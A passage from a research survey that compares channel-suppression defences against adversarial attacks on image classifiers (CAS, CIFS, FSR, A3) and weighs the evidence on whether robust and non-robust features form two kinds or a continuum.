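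Bai and colleagues had anticipated this concern and attacked their module directly. The module's own predictions were 47.99% accurate under PGD, 1.5 points above the network without CAS. They used one module where Yan and colleagues used two, which may explain the different outcome. They also found that adding the classifier without the rescaling lowered accuracy under PGD to 44.20%, and concluded that suppression is essential. However, rescaling that only hid the gradients would give the same result.

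### Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection

Yan and colleagues' own defence, Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS), uses the two most likely classes instead of one. A small probe network computes class scores from a layer's activations. The relevance of channel k is how fast the sum of the two highest scores rises when every position in the channel rises by the same amount δ_k:

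g_k = ∂(p_first + p_second) / ∂δ_k.

CIFS then multiplies the channel by

m_k = exp(g_k) / Σ_j exp(g_j),

which is close to zero for the least relevant channels. In training, the true label replaces the probe's first choice.

If the module uses the top two classes, it can recover from a mistake. An adversarially trained network ranked the correct class first on 46.62% of attacked pictures, but in its top two on 71.71%. Fooling the probe was enough to fool the whole network when the module used only the top class. When it used two, 54.96% of the network's final answers were correct under an attack on the probe, compared with 48.72% of the probe's own answers.

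The mask still adapts only coarsely to each image. CIFS uses a linear probe in the last block, and a linear function has a constant gradient, so g depends only on which two classes rank highest. With ten classes, CIFS has only 45 possible masks and CAS has ten. Neither defence measures how much an attack has changed any particular channel.

Yan and colleagues attacked CIFS with seven weightings of the two losses and reported the lowest accuracy for each type of attack. Under 100-step PGD, the lowest accuracy was 48.70% with CIFS and 44.72% without it. Taking the worst result for each image would have been stricter. They evaluated each network at the end of training, when the ordinary network had already overfitted. At its best epoch, the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 49.47% and the CIFS version 49.76%. For a larger network, the best scores were 54.17% without CIFS and 52.03% with it. Most of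 the benefit was therefore protection against overfitting late in training, which stopping earlier also provides. Adding CIFS to TRADES lowered accuracy from 48.83% to 43.65%.

### Feature Separation and Recalibration

CAS and CIFS try to suppress unhelpful channels. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, argue that fragile activations still carry useful information. (This is a different group from Kim, Lee and Ro, who sorted channels by noise.) Their method, FSR, has two stages:

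1. A small network gives every position in every channel a robustness score r. A mask m, which at test time works out as 1/(1 + e^(−10r)), splits the activations f into a "robust" part m·f and a "non-robust" part (1 − m)·f.
2. A second small network R computes a correction for the non-robust part, which becomes (1 − m)·f + (1 − m)·R((1 − m)·f). FSR adds this to the robust part and passes on the sum.

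During training, a shared classifier learns to predict the true label from both the robust part and the corrected part, and the most likely wrong label from the non-robust part. The split therefore depends on which class an activation supports, not directly on how far a perturbation can move it. Unlike the masks of Kim, Lee and Ro, the split doesn't require the true label at test time.

Kim and colleagues passed each part on alone and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

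| Activations passed on | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Robust part | 45.82% |
| Non-robust part | 28.39% |
| Non-robust part after correction | 44.52% |
| Robust part plus corrected part | 46.41% |

The non-robust part's accuracy is well above the 10% expected from guessing, even though training pushed it towards wrong answers, so the two parts seem to differ in degree. Dropping the non-robust part lowers accuracy by only 0.59 points.

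FSR raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.30 points over adversarial training, but it also added about 1.26 million weights to a network of 11.17 million. A version that corrected all the activations, without separating them, gained 1.36 points. More than half of the gain is thus available without identifying any fragile activations. To test the mask itself, Kim and colleagues replaced it with a random one. They counted a picture as correct only if it survived FGSM, two lengths of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack:

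| Activations corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (adversarial training only) | 45.51% |
| Lowest activations | 46.42% |
| Random | 46.77% |
| All | 47.60% |
| Chosen by the learned mask | 48.34% |

The learned mask beats a random one by 1.57 points, which is the best evidence here that a learned score captures something about individual activations. But it beats correcting every activation by only 0.74 points, and Kim and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with a random mask under AutoAttack.

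### The 2026 comparison

In June 2026, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, tested all three defences alongside their own module, A3. These are their results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Module | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Gap between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% | 4.84 |
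| CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% | 6.62 |
| CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% | 7.65 |
| FSR | 82.78% | 51.45% | 45.92% | 5.53 |
| A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% | 11.38 |

On this network, every module raises accuracy under PGD, but CAS and CIFS lower it under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues tested 18 combinations of architecture, dataset and form of adversarial training, and CAS and CIFS lowered accuracy under AutoAttack in all of them. FSR raised it in 14 and A3 in all 18.

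Each of the four papers also reports AutoAttack results for its own version of this ResNet-18, and together they follow a pattern:

| Tested by | No module | CAS | CIFS | FSR | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 41.90% | **44.74%** | | | |
| Yan and colleagues | 44.00% | 42.70% | **46.20%** | | |
| Kim and colleagues | 44.11% | 44.23% | 43.94% | **46.41%** | |
| Gonçalves and colleagues | 44.28% | 43.40% | 43.65% | 45.92% | **47.28%** |

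Bold figures are each group's results for its own defence. Every group found a gain of two to three points for its own module, but later groups found almost no gain, or a loss, for CAS and CIFS. Only FSR's gain has held up when another group tested it. Some of the disagreement comes from how the groups ran their tests. For example, Yan and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's component attacks, on 2,000 pictures.

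A gain of this size also doesn't require finding fragile channels. In the 2026 comparison, fine-tuning with Zhu and colleagues' method, which adds no module and masks no channels, reached 46.21%, slightly more than FSR.

### What A3 changes at test time

A3 computes a nearly binary mask m over the channels of a late layer. It then compares the total activation of the masked channels, s₂, with that of all channels, s₁:

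w = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁).

The defence multiplies the masked channels by 1 − w and the others by w. If s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, then w is 0.67, so the masked channels keep 33% of their value and the others 67%. During training, a second copy scales the channels up by the same proportions instead of down. One extra loss penalises the network if the damped copy has a higher classification loss on attacked pictures than the amplified copy. Another loss pulls the damped outputs for clean and attacked pictures together and pushes them away from the amplified output.

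Gonçalves and colleagues then changed the module at test time without retraining the network, which is the kind of intervention that can isolate the effect of damping:

| Module at test time | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping, as designed | 58.66% | 52.33% | 47.28% |
| Switched off | 51.56% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| Amplifying | 50.38% | 50.69% | 45.92% |
| Masked channels deleted | 51.02% | 51.22% | 46.55% |
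| Only masked channels kept | 19.65% | 16.34% | 15.13% |

With the module off, the network still scores 2.44 points above ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack. About four-fifths of A3's gain therefore comes from what the network learned in training, and the remaining 0.56 points from rescaling the channels. Even the amplifying mode, which should make predictions worse, beats the ordinary network. Deleting the masked channels lowers accuracy by 0.17 points compared with leaving them alone, which suggests they are not an important source of errors.

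Under PGD, by contrast, switching the module on adds 7.10 points. This is probably because damping makes the network less confident, which weakens PGD's usual loss. That loss pushes up each wrong class in proportion to its probability. Suppose the class scores are 6 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 1 for each of the other eight classes. "Dog" then gets 87% of the upward push. Halving all the scores leaves the prediction unchanged, but "dog" now gets only 48%, and just over half the push goes to classes that have little chance of overtaking "cat". The Carlini–Wagner attack concentrates on the highest-scoring wrong class regardless of scale, and the module adds only 0.71 points against it.

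The measured confidence fits this explanation. On pictures misclassified under 100-step PGD, average confidence was 63.77% for the ordinary network and 43.78% with A3 damping. Gonçalves and colleagues present the lower confidence as a benefit, since the network is less sure of its wrong answers. This may well be useful, but it doesn't make the network more robust. Temperature scaling produced a similar false appearance of robustness in the tests of Robust Feature Inference.

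Gonçalves and colleagues also plotted a histogram of average activations and found two peaks for attacked pictures in the network trained with A3. They suggest that the attack caused the activations in the lower peak. The ordinary network had no second peak, so it appears to result from training with A3. The histogram shows only the size of activations, which is weak evidence about whether the underlying features are robust.

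### Adaptive attacks and the defenders' checks

The clearest failure of a defence that suppresses activations is k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest values in each layer. Its designers intended it to invalidate gradients. With a tenth of the values kept, they reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after standard training and 50.0% after adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture at each step of their attack, smoothing out the jumps in the loss. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% after standard training and 0.16% after adversarial training.

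The adversarially trained version was therefore much worse than ordinary adversarial training, presumably because the attack used in training could not find damaging perturbations either. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences they broke. Every group acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which didn't reply.

Defences that run an optimisation while classifying each picture have fared little better. Croce and colleagues tested nine, one of which adds corrections to the intermediate activations of a standard network. Its designers had reported 34.5% accuracy at an attack budget of 2/255, but Croce and colleagues measured 5.6%. This defence also takes 59 times the usual running time. Four of the nine made an already robust network weaker. These results don't apply directly to CAS, CIFS, FSR and A3, which run no such optimisation, but they show how easily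 a correction that depends on the picture can make a defence look stronger than it is under a standard attack.

According to the papers that introduced CAS, FSR and A3, gradient masking does not explain their results. Bai and colleagues cite CAS's gain under AutoAttack and its fall in accuracy from 79.15% at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 2.48% at 32/255. Kim and colleagues report that FSR's accuracy falls with more attack steps, reaches 0% with an unlimited budget, and is lower under gradient attacks than under attacks that only query the network. Gonçalves and colleagues report similar checks for A3. But CAS passed the budget test and still lost its advantage when Yan and colleagues attacked one module alone. These checks can expose a badly broken attack but are too coarse to confirm a gain of two or three points.

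Gonçalves and colleagues report no attack tailored to A3, although the off switch seems to make one easy. An attacker could compute perturbations with the module off and apply them with it on. Tramèr and colleagues note that transferred perturbations are strong when the two networks are nearly identical, and here the networks share every weight outside the module. The attacker would need to maximise the loss on every picture, because AutoAttack returns the clean picture whenever it fails. For one of the nine test-time defences, this inflated accuracy under transferred perturbations to 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues transferred perturbations that maximised the loss, accuracy was 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the network without the defence.

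## Whether features fall into two kinds or along a continuum

Defences that damp "non-robust" channels assume that a network's features are either robust or non-robust, and that a mask can separate the two. Much of the research that followed Ilyas and colleagues makes the same assumption. The alternative is that features range from very fragile to very robust, with no natural dividing point.

### What would count as evidence

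A direct test is to plot each useful feature's robust usefulness against the perturbation budget and find its critical radius. The critical radii should form two clusters with few features in between if there are two kinds of feature, or spread out without a gap if features lie along a continuum.

A count at one budget can't tell these cases apart. Suppose a layer has 600 useful features whose critical radii range evenly from 0.5/255 to 32/255, with 100 features in each doubling. In another layer, 300 features have radii between 0.5/255 and 1/255, and the other 300 have radii between 16/255 and 32/255. The table shows what share of the features would count as non-robust:

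| Budget | Evenly spread radii | Two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 17% | 50% |
| 2/255 | 33% | 50% |
| 4/255 | 50% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 67% | 50% |
| 16/255 | 83% | 50% |

The two layers look the same at a budget of 4/255. Telling them apart requires testing a range of budgets, because the share keeps rising with the budget when the radii are evenly spread but stays flat where there is a gap in the radii.

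The result also depends on which functions the researcher includes, and the set of all linear directions always contains a continuum. For a linear feature under an ℓ2 budget, dividing the usefulness by the standardised gradient norm cancels the standard deviation, so with two equally common classes the critical radius is half the distance between the class averages along the feature's direction. If the averages are 6 units apart, the direction that joins them has a critical radius of 3, a direction tilted by 60 degrees from it has a radius of 1.5, and one at right angles has a radius of zero.

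Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects more generally that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. The counterpart could match the robust feature on every natural image and have the opposite sign on all other inputs, so that a tiny unnatural change flips it. Nakkiran therefore calls the 2019 definition vacuous. The objection is weaker for features that a network actually computes, so the test should use a set of features taken from the network itself, such as its neurons.

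Even then, two kinds of feature could look like a continuum if neurons mix them. The earlier features A and B had critical radii of 3.0 and 0.12. If they are uncorrelated and have perpendicular gradients, a neuron that computes 0.98 · A + 0.2 · B has a critical radius of about 0.7. If the weight on B is only 0.04, the radius is about 2.2. Neurons that mix A and B in many proportions would fill the gap between the two radii. Useless features can cause the opposite error. Their usefulness is near zero, which makes their critical radii near zero, so a plot that included them could show a false cluster of fragile features.

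### Training sets built from robust or non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues built training sets meant to carry mainly one kind of feature, and tested what a new network could learn from each. To make each picture in the robust set, they chose a picture x, altered an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network gave both nearly the same penultimate-layer activations, and labelled the altered picture with x's class. Standard training on these pictures produced a network with good accuracy on clean test pictures and some robustness. When they used a standard network to make the pictures instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

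Two further training sets were meant to make only non-robust features useful. For each picture, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class, attacked a standard network until it predicted that class, and labelled the perturbed picture accordingly. A perturbed dog might have the label "cat", although it still looks like a dog. In one set the new class was random, and in the other it followed a fixed rule, so that all dogs, say, became cats. These are the accuracies on ordinary test pictures with their correct labels:

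| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The random labels allow robust feature leakage, in which the attack makes a robust feature slightly predictive of the new label. Suppose a feature is 1 on cats and −1 on dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1. After random relabelling, its correlation with the new labels is zero. The attack then moves it towards each new label and raises the correlation to 0.1. A network that learns from this weak signal could classify ordinary cats and dogs perfectly using only the robust feature.

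The fixed rule prevents this. If it relabels all cats as "dogs" and all dogs as "cats", the feature's correlation with the new labels is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it. A network that learned from these labels to rely on the feature would get ordinary test pictures wrong.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect with ten linear features that provably withstand small perturbations. A linear classifier using only these features scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random labels, but 6.81% after training with the fixed rule, which is worse than guessing. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that appears to be the ImageNet figure. If the total is instead the CIFAR-10 figure of 63.3%, leakage could account for more than a third of it, and nonlinear features might leak more.

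The fixed-rule result is therefore good evidence that useful features with small critical radii exist, but it provides little evidence about whether a gap separates them from features with large radii. The CIFAR-10 attack had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If critical radii formed a continuum, the attack would make features with radii well below 0.5 indicate the new class, while those with radii well above 0.5 would still indicate the old one. A new network could learn from both groups, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures would depend on the balance between them.

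Nakkiran's replication shows such a balance. With ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, the new network gave ordinary test pictures their correct label 23.7% of the time and the fixed rule's label 40.4% of the time. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that their networks learned the non-robust association better than the robust one. Nakkiran's ℓ2 result agrees with this, but the ℓ∞ result does not.

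Nakkiran also found adversarial examples that seem to carry no useful features. The attack pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten others correct. It fooled its target on 98.6% of pictures, but only 0.8% of the perturbations had the same effect on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. A network trained on these perturbed pictures under the fixed rule classified 2.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such "bugs" exist and say they never claimed that useful features explain every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those that do not.

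### Entanglement and slightly robust networks

Springer and colleagues asked whether non-robust features respond to meaningless quirks of a dataset or to small parts of the things that robust features detect. They call the second kind entangled with robust features. A dog's nose, for example, is part of a dog, but it is a small pattern that an adversary can easily alter.

To test this, they trained a "zero-robust" classifier on perturbed pictures with random new labels, so that robust features should be uncorrelated with the labels. They then tested it on robustified pictures, made with the method Ilyas and colleagues used for the robust training set. If only robust features are useful in these test pictures, a classifier that relies on non-robust features should do no better than chance, unless robust and non-robust features respond to the same patterns.

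Leakage could also produce a good score, so Springer and colleagues added a "negative-robust" classifier trained with the fixed rule. Its robust features should point to the wrong class and lower its accuracy. The columns give the ℓ2 training budget of the network that made the test pictures:

| Classifier | 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, zero-robust | 38.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
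| CIFAR-10, negative-robust | 31.8% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, zero-robust | 24.8% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, negative-robust | 25.4% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on ImageNet-9, a set of small ImageNet pictures in nine classes. At budget 0, a standard network made the test pictures, so they can contain non-robust patterns, and a good score on them is not evidence of entanglement. At the other budgets, the negative-robust classifier, which serves as the control, scores only one to four points above chance on CIFAR-10, so leakage could explain much of the zero-robust classifier's 21–23%. The ImageNet-9 results are better evidence because the control scores about twice chance there.

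Springer and colleagues also say that accuracy falls as the budget grows, and suggest that more robust networks ignore more of the useful features. Their figures hardly support this, because almost all of the drop on CIFAR-10 occurs between budgets of 0 and 1/16, and the zero-robust classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-9 rises.

Entanglement would make a continuum more plausible but wouldn't prove one. A nose, a face and a whole dog are patterns of increasing size, and changing a larger pattern usually takes a larger perturbation. Features that respond to these nested patterns could easily have critical radii all along the range from small to large.

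The same paper reports a more gradual pattern for a standard network. Its accuracy on the robustified CIFAR-10 pictures was 58.3% at budget 0, peaked at 1/32, and then fell to 79.9% at 1/16 and 56.3% at 1. Springer and colleagues conclude that a standard network shares more features with slightly robust networks, which are adversarially trained at small budgets, than with another standard network.

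Their follow-up, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, measures this overlap on ImageNet. They altered one picture, by at most 16/255, so that a source network's penultimate activations came as close as possible to those for a target picture. They then compared the activations for the same two pictures in a different network, using cosine similarity. A high value means that the patterns that moved the source's features also moved the other network's features. The columns give the ℓ2 budget used to train the source, a ResNet-50:

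| Other network | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.401 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.505 | 0.594 | 0.543 | 0.404 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.087 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

The overlap rises and then falls gradually for all four networks, two convolutional and two transformers. The rise suggests that adversarial training at small budgets favours features that many networks share. Springer and colleagues attribute the fall to very robust networks not using many of the features that standard networks use. The fall may also occur because a very robust source network is harder to manipulate, so the altered picture may not match its target well even in that network.

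If there were a wide gap in the critical radii, networks trained with any budget inside it should learn much the same features. These figures show no clear plateau, apart from a fairly flat stretch between about 0.1 and 0.5. But each number is an average over a whole layer, which could smooth out a jump.

### The order in which networks learn features

If robust and non-robust features were two distinct kinds, a network might learn them at different times. Benz and colleagues looked for this by tracking three measures during training. Clean accuracy represents the usefulness of the network's features, and accuracy under attack represents their robust usefulness. The third measure is meant to capture robustness alone, and they call it Local Input Gradient Similarity (LIGS):

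average of ∇L(x) · ∇L(x + ν) / (‖∇L(x)‖ · ‖∇L(x + ν)‖).

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, and ν is a small amount of random noise. A LIGS of 1 means the gradient keeps its direction when the picture changes slightly, so the loss is close to linear nearby. LIGS fell over time in standard training but stayed near 1 in adversarial training. Benz and colleagues infer that standard networks learn mainly robust features at first and non-robust ones later.

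However, LIGS is a poor substitute for a robustness score. A two-class linear classifier always has a LIGS of 1, because its loss gradient points in the same direction for every picture with the same label. Classifiers built from feature A or feature B alone would both score 1, although A's critical radius is 25 times as large as B's. Penalising low LIGS during training made networks more robust, so LIGS and robustness are related in practice. Benz and colleagues interpret LIGS as the ratio of robust to non-robust features, but LIGS could also fall if every feature became slightly more fragile.

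Their experiment with conflicting labels is better evidence about the order. They started from robustified pictures of one class and added small perturbations towards a different class. A ResNet-18 trained on these pictures soon reached about 80% accuracy on the robust patterns' classes. That accuracy then fell sharply, while accuracy on the perturbations' classes rose slowly and eventually overtook it.

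This switch depended on batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel by its mean and spread over the current batch of pictures. Without it, the network relied on the robust patterns throughout. It also could not learn anything from the perturbed pictures with random labels, and its accuracy there stayed at 10%. Batch normalisation also made ordinary networks more fragile. It raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.15% to 95.6%, but lowered its accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 from 29.24% to 9.15%.

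Other work gives mixed results. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) compares activations for clean and corrupted images during training. The activations became steadily less alike in the early layers and fluctuated without a clear trend in the deeper layers. This is consistent with a loss of robustness during training, though the study concerns ordinary corruptions rather than adversarial attacks. By contrast, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that non-robust features dominate early in standard training for one model of structured data. Which kind of feature networks learn first may therefore depend on how strong each signal is in the data.

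A network can also lose robustness late in training without starting to use a second kind of feature. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish all-black from all-white pictures with some pixel noise, a task with an obvious robust solution. A tenth of the labels were wrong. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. Once it had fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test picture.

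### Usefulness under other kinds of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features are really useful. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by the method of Ilyas and colleagues, using a supervised network, meaning one trained on labels. They then trained new networks on each version in four ways:

- Supervised learning uses the labels directly.
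- Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same picture.
- Masked image modelling hides parts of a picture and teaches a network to fill them in.
- Diffusion training teaches a network to remove noise.

Li and colleagues then used a linear head on each network's features to measure how well those features predicted the label. They divided each accuracy by the accuracy after the same training on ordinary pictures, and took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny ImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134, though non-robust features did fairly well under supervised learning, with a ratio of 0.645. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

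The result is striking, but calling the features "not real" overstates it. If training on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures gave 80% accuracy, a ratio of 0.307 would mean about 25%, which is still well above chance. The original definition also requires only that a feature correlate with the label, not that every training method can find it. Contrastive learning could easily miss a faint pattern that predicts the label.

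Li and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on the robust training sets are themselves robust. A network trained on one set with supervised learning had 14.35% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 12.37% under AutoAttack. A network trained on another such set with contrastive learning had 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack. A robust training set therefore doesn't cleanly isolate robust features. It preserves what one adversarially trained network responds to, but a new network can still learn fragile features from the same images.

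Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) report another apparent exception in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*. They trained small classifiers to distinguish drones from everything else, on top of three frozen ImageNet networks. They then perturbed pictures to push these classifiers towards random labels, and trained new classifiers on the perturbed pictures. With perturbation budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, the new classifiers recognised the perturbations' labels almost perfectly for MobileNetV3 and ResNet-18, but did no better than chance for EfficientNetB0.

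These budgets are much too large to separate robust features from non-robust ones. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the adversary turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Every feature then has the same value on both classes, so none can have positive robust usefulness if the classes are equally common. At the more usual budget of 4/255, the perturbations contained some useful signal for all three networks, although the attack was only mildly effective at that budget.

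More recent evidence from medicine supports the usefulness of non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, from April 2026, repeats the random-label experiment on five collections of small medical images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. In all five, networks trained only on the perturbed images scored above chance on the ordinary test images. Balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, was 59.24% on tissue samples (11% for guessing) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (50% for guessing).

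This evidence is broader than results from CIFAR-10 alone, but because the labels were random, leakage could have affected the results, and the paper has no fixed-rule control. It also covers only supervised classification, so it doesn't address the point raised by Li and colleagues. Its comparison with adversarially trained networks does show a practical drawback of fragile features. On tissue samples, adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% on ordinary images but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on corrupted ones.

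A feature that is useful on average can mislead a network on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' errors to non-robust features.

### The case for two kinds

The best argument for two kinds is that robust and non-robust features seem to differ in ways that aren't part of their definitions. Pictures built from non-robust features look like noise to people. Experiments by Benz and colleagues suggest that networks learn non-robust features later and need batch normalisation to do so. Li and colleagues found that these features transfer badly between types of training. A real division between the two kinds is a reasonable explanation for why these properties occur together.

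The weakness of this argument is that each experiment compares only two extremes, usually pictures from a standard network and pictures from an adversarially trained one. Two extremes can differ consistently even along a continuum, just as very short and very tall people differ in weight and shoe size. To test for two kinds, researchers would need to make training sets with networks trained at many budgets and check whether properties such as transfer between kinds of training change suddenly or gradually. The overlap measurements of Springer and colleagues come closest to this design, and the overlap changed gradually.

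Some studies assume that features fall into two kinds, so they can't provide evidence for that division. Elimadi built the two groups into the toy data, and the 2024 proof about the order of learning also relies on toy data with the groups built in. Kim and colleagues created the groups by splitting channels at a threshold.

### The case for a continuum

Ilyas and colleagues' own theory supports a continuum, although they describe it as containing a dichotomy. They consider two classes with Gaussian distributions, centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ. The best classifier weights the input by Σ⁻¹μ, so it relies heavily on directions with little variation. Under an ℓ2 attack, and after a slight simplification of the problem, robust training at small enough budgets learns the same μ but replaces Σ with

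Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ tends to grow with the budget. The table applies this formula with 1/λ = 0.1 to three equally useful directions, each with a usefulness of about 0.45:

| Variance along the direction | Critical radius | Share of standard weight kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 7% |

Robust training reduces the weight on every direction, with larger reductions for more fragile directions, and no threshold separates the directions it keeps from those it drops. Features could still fall into two kinds if the data had a gap in the directions' robustness radii, but the theory doesn't establish whether real images have such a gap.

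Measurements of single features also tend to show gradual change. Goh found that linear directions became less robust as their frequency increased. Fel and colleagues found that features became less robust to noise as their complexity increased, whether they measured the variance or the range of a feature's values. Neither result is conclusive, because Goh's directions come from the images and not from a trained network, and Fel and colleagues used only random noise.

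The studies differ in what they measured, and only some scored single features:

| Study | Unit | Score uses the label | Attack targets each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh | Single linear directions | Yes | Yes, exactly |
| Tsilivis and Kempe | Single kernel features | Yes | Yes, with one gradient step |
| Guo and colleagues | Single neurons | No | Yes |
| Fel and colleagues | Single dictionary features | No | No, random noise |
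| Kim and colleagues | Single channels | Yes, with likely leakage | No, random noise |
| Springer and colleagues, follow-up | Whole layers | No | No |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Whole networks | Yes | No |
| Springer and colleagues, entanglement | Whole networks | Yes | No |
| Benz and colleagues | Whole networks | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Whole networks | Yes | No |
| Lau and colleagues | Whole networks | Yes | No |
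| *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* | Whole networks | Yes | No |

Of these, only Goh's scores give a critical radius for each feature. The closest equivalent for a network is the kernel features, but their robustness was measured at only one perturbation budget. Nobody seems to have published the distribution of critical radii for the neurons or dictionary features of a trained image classifier.
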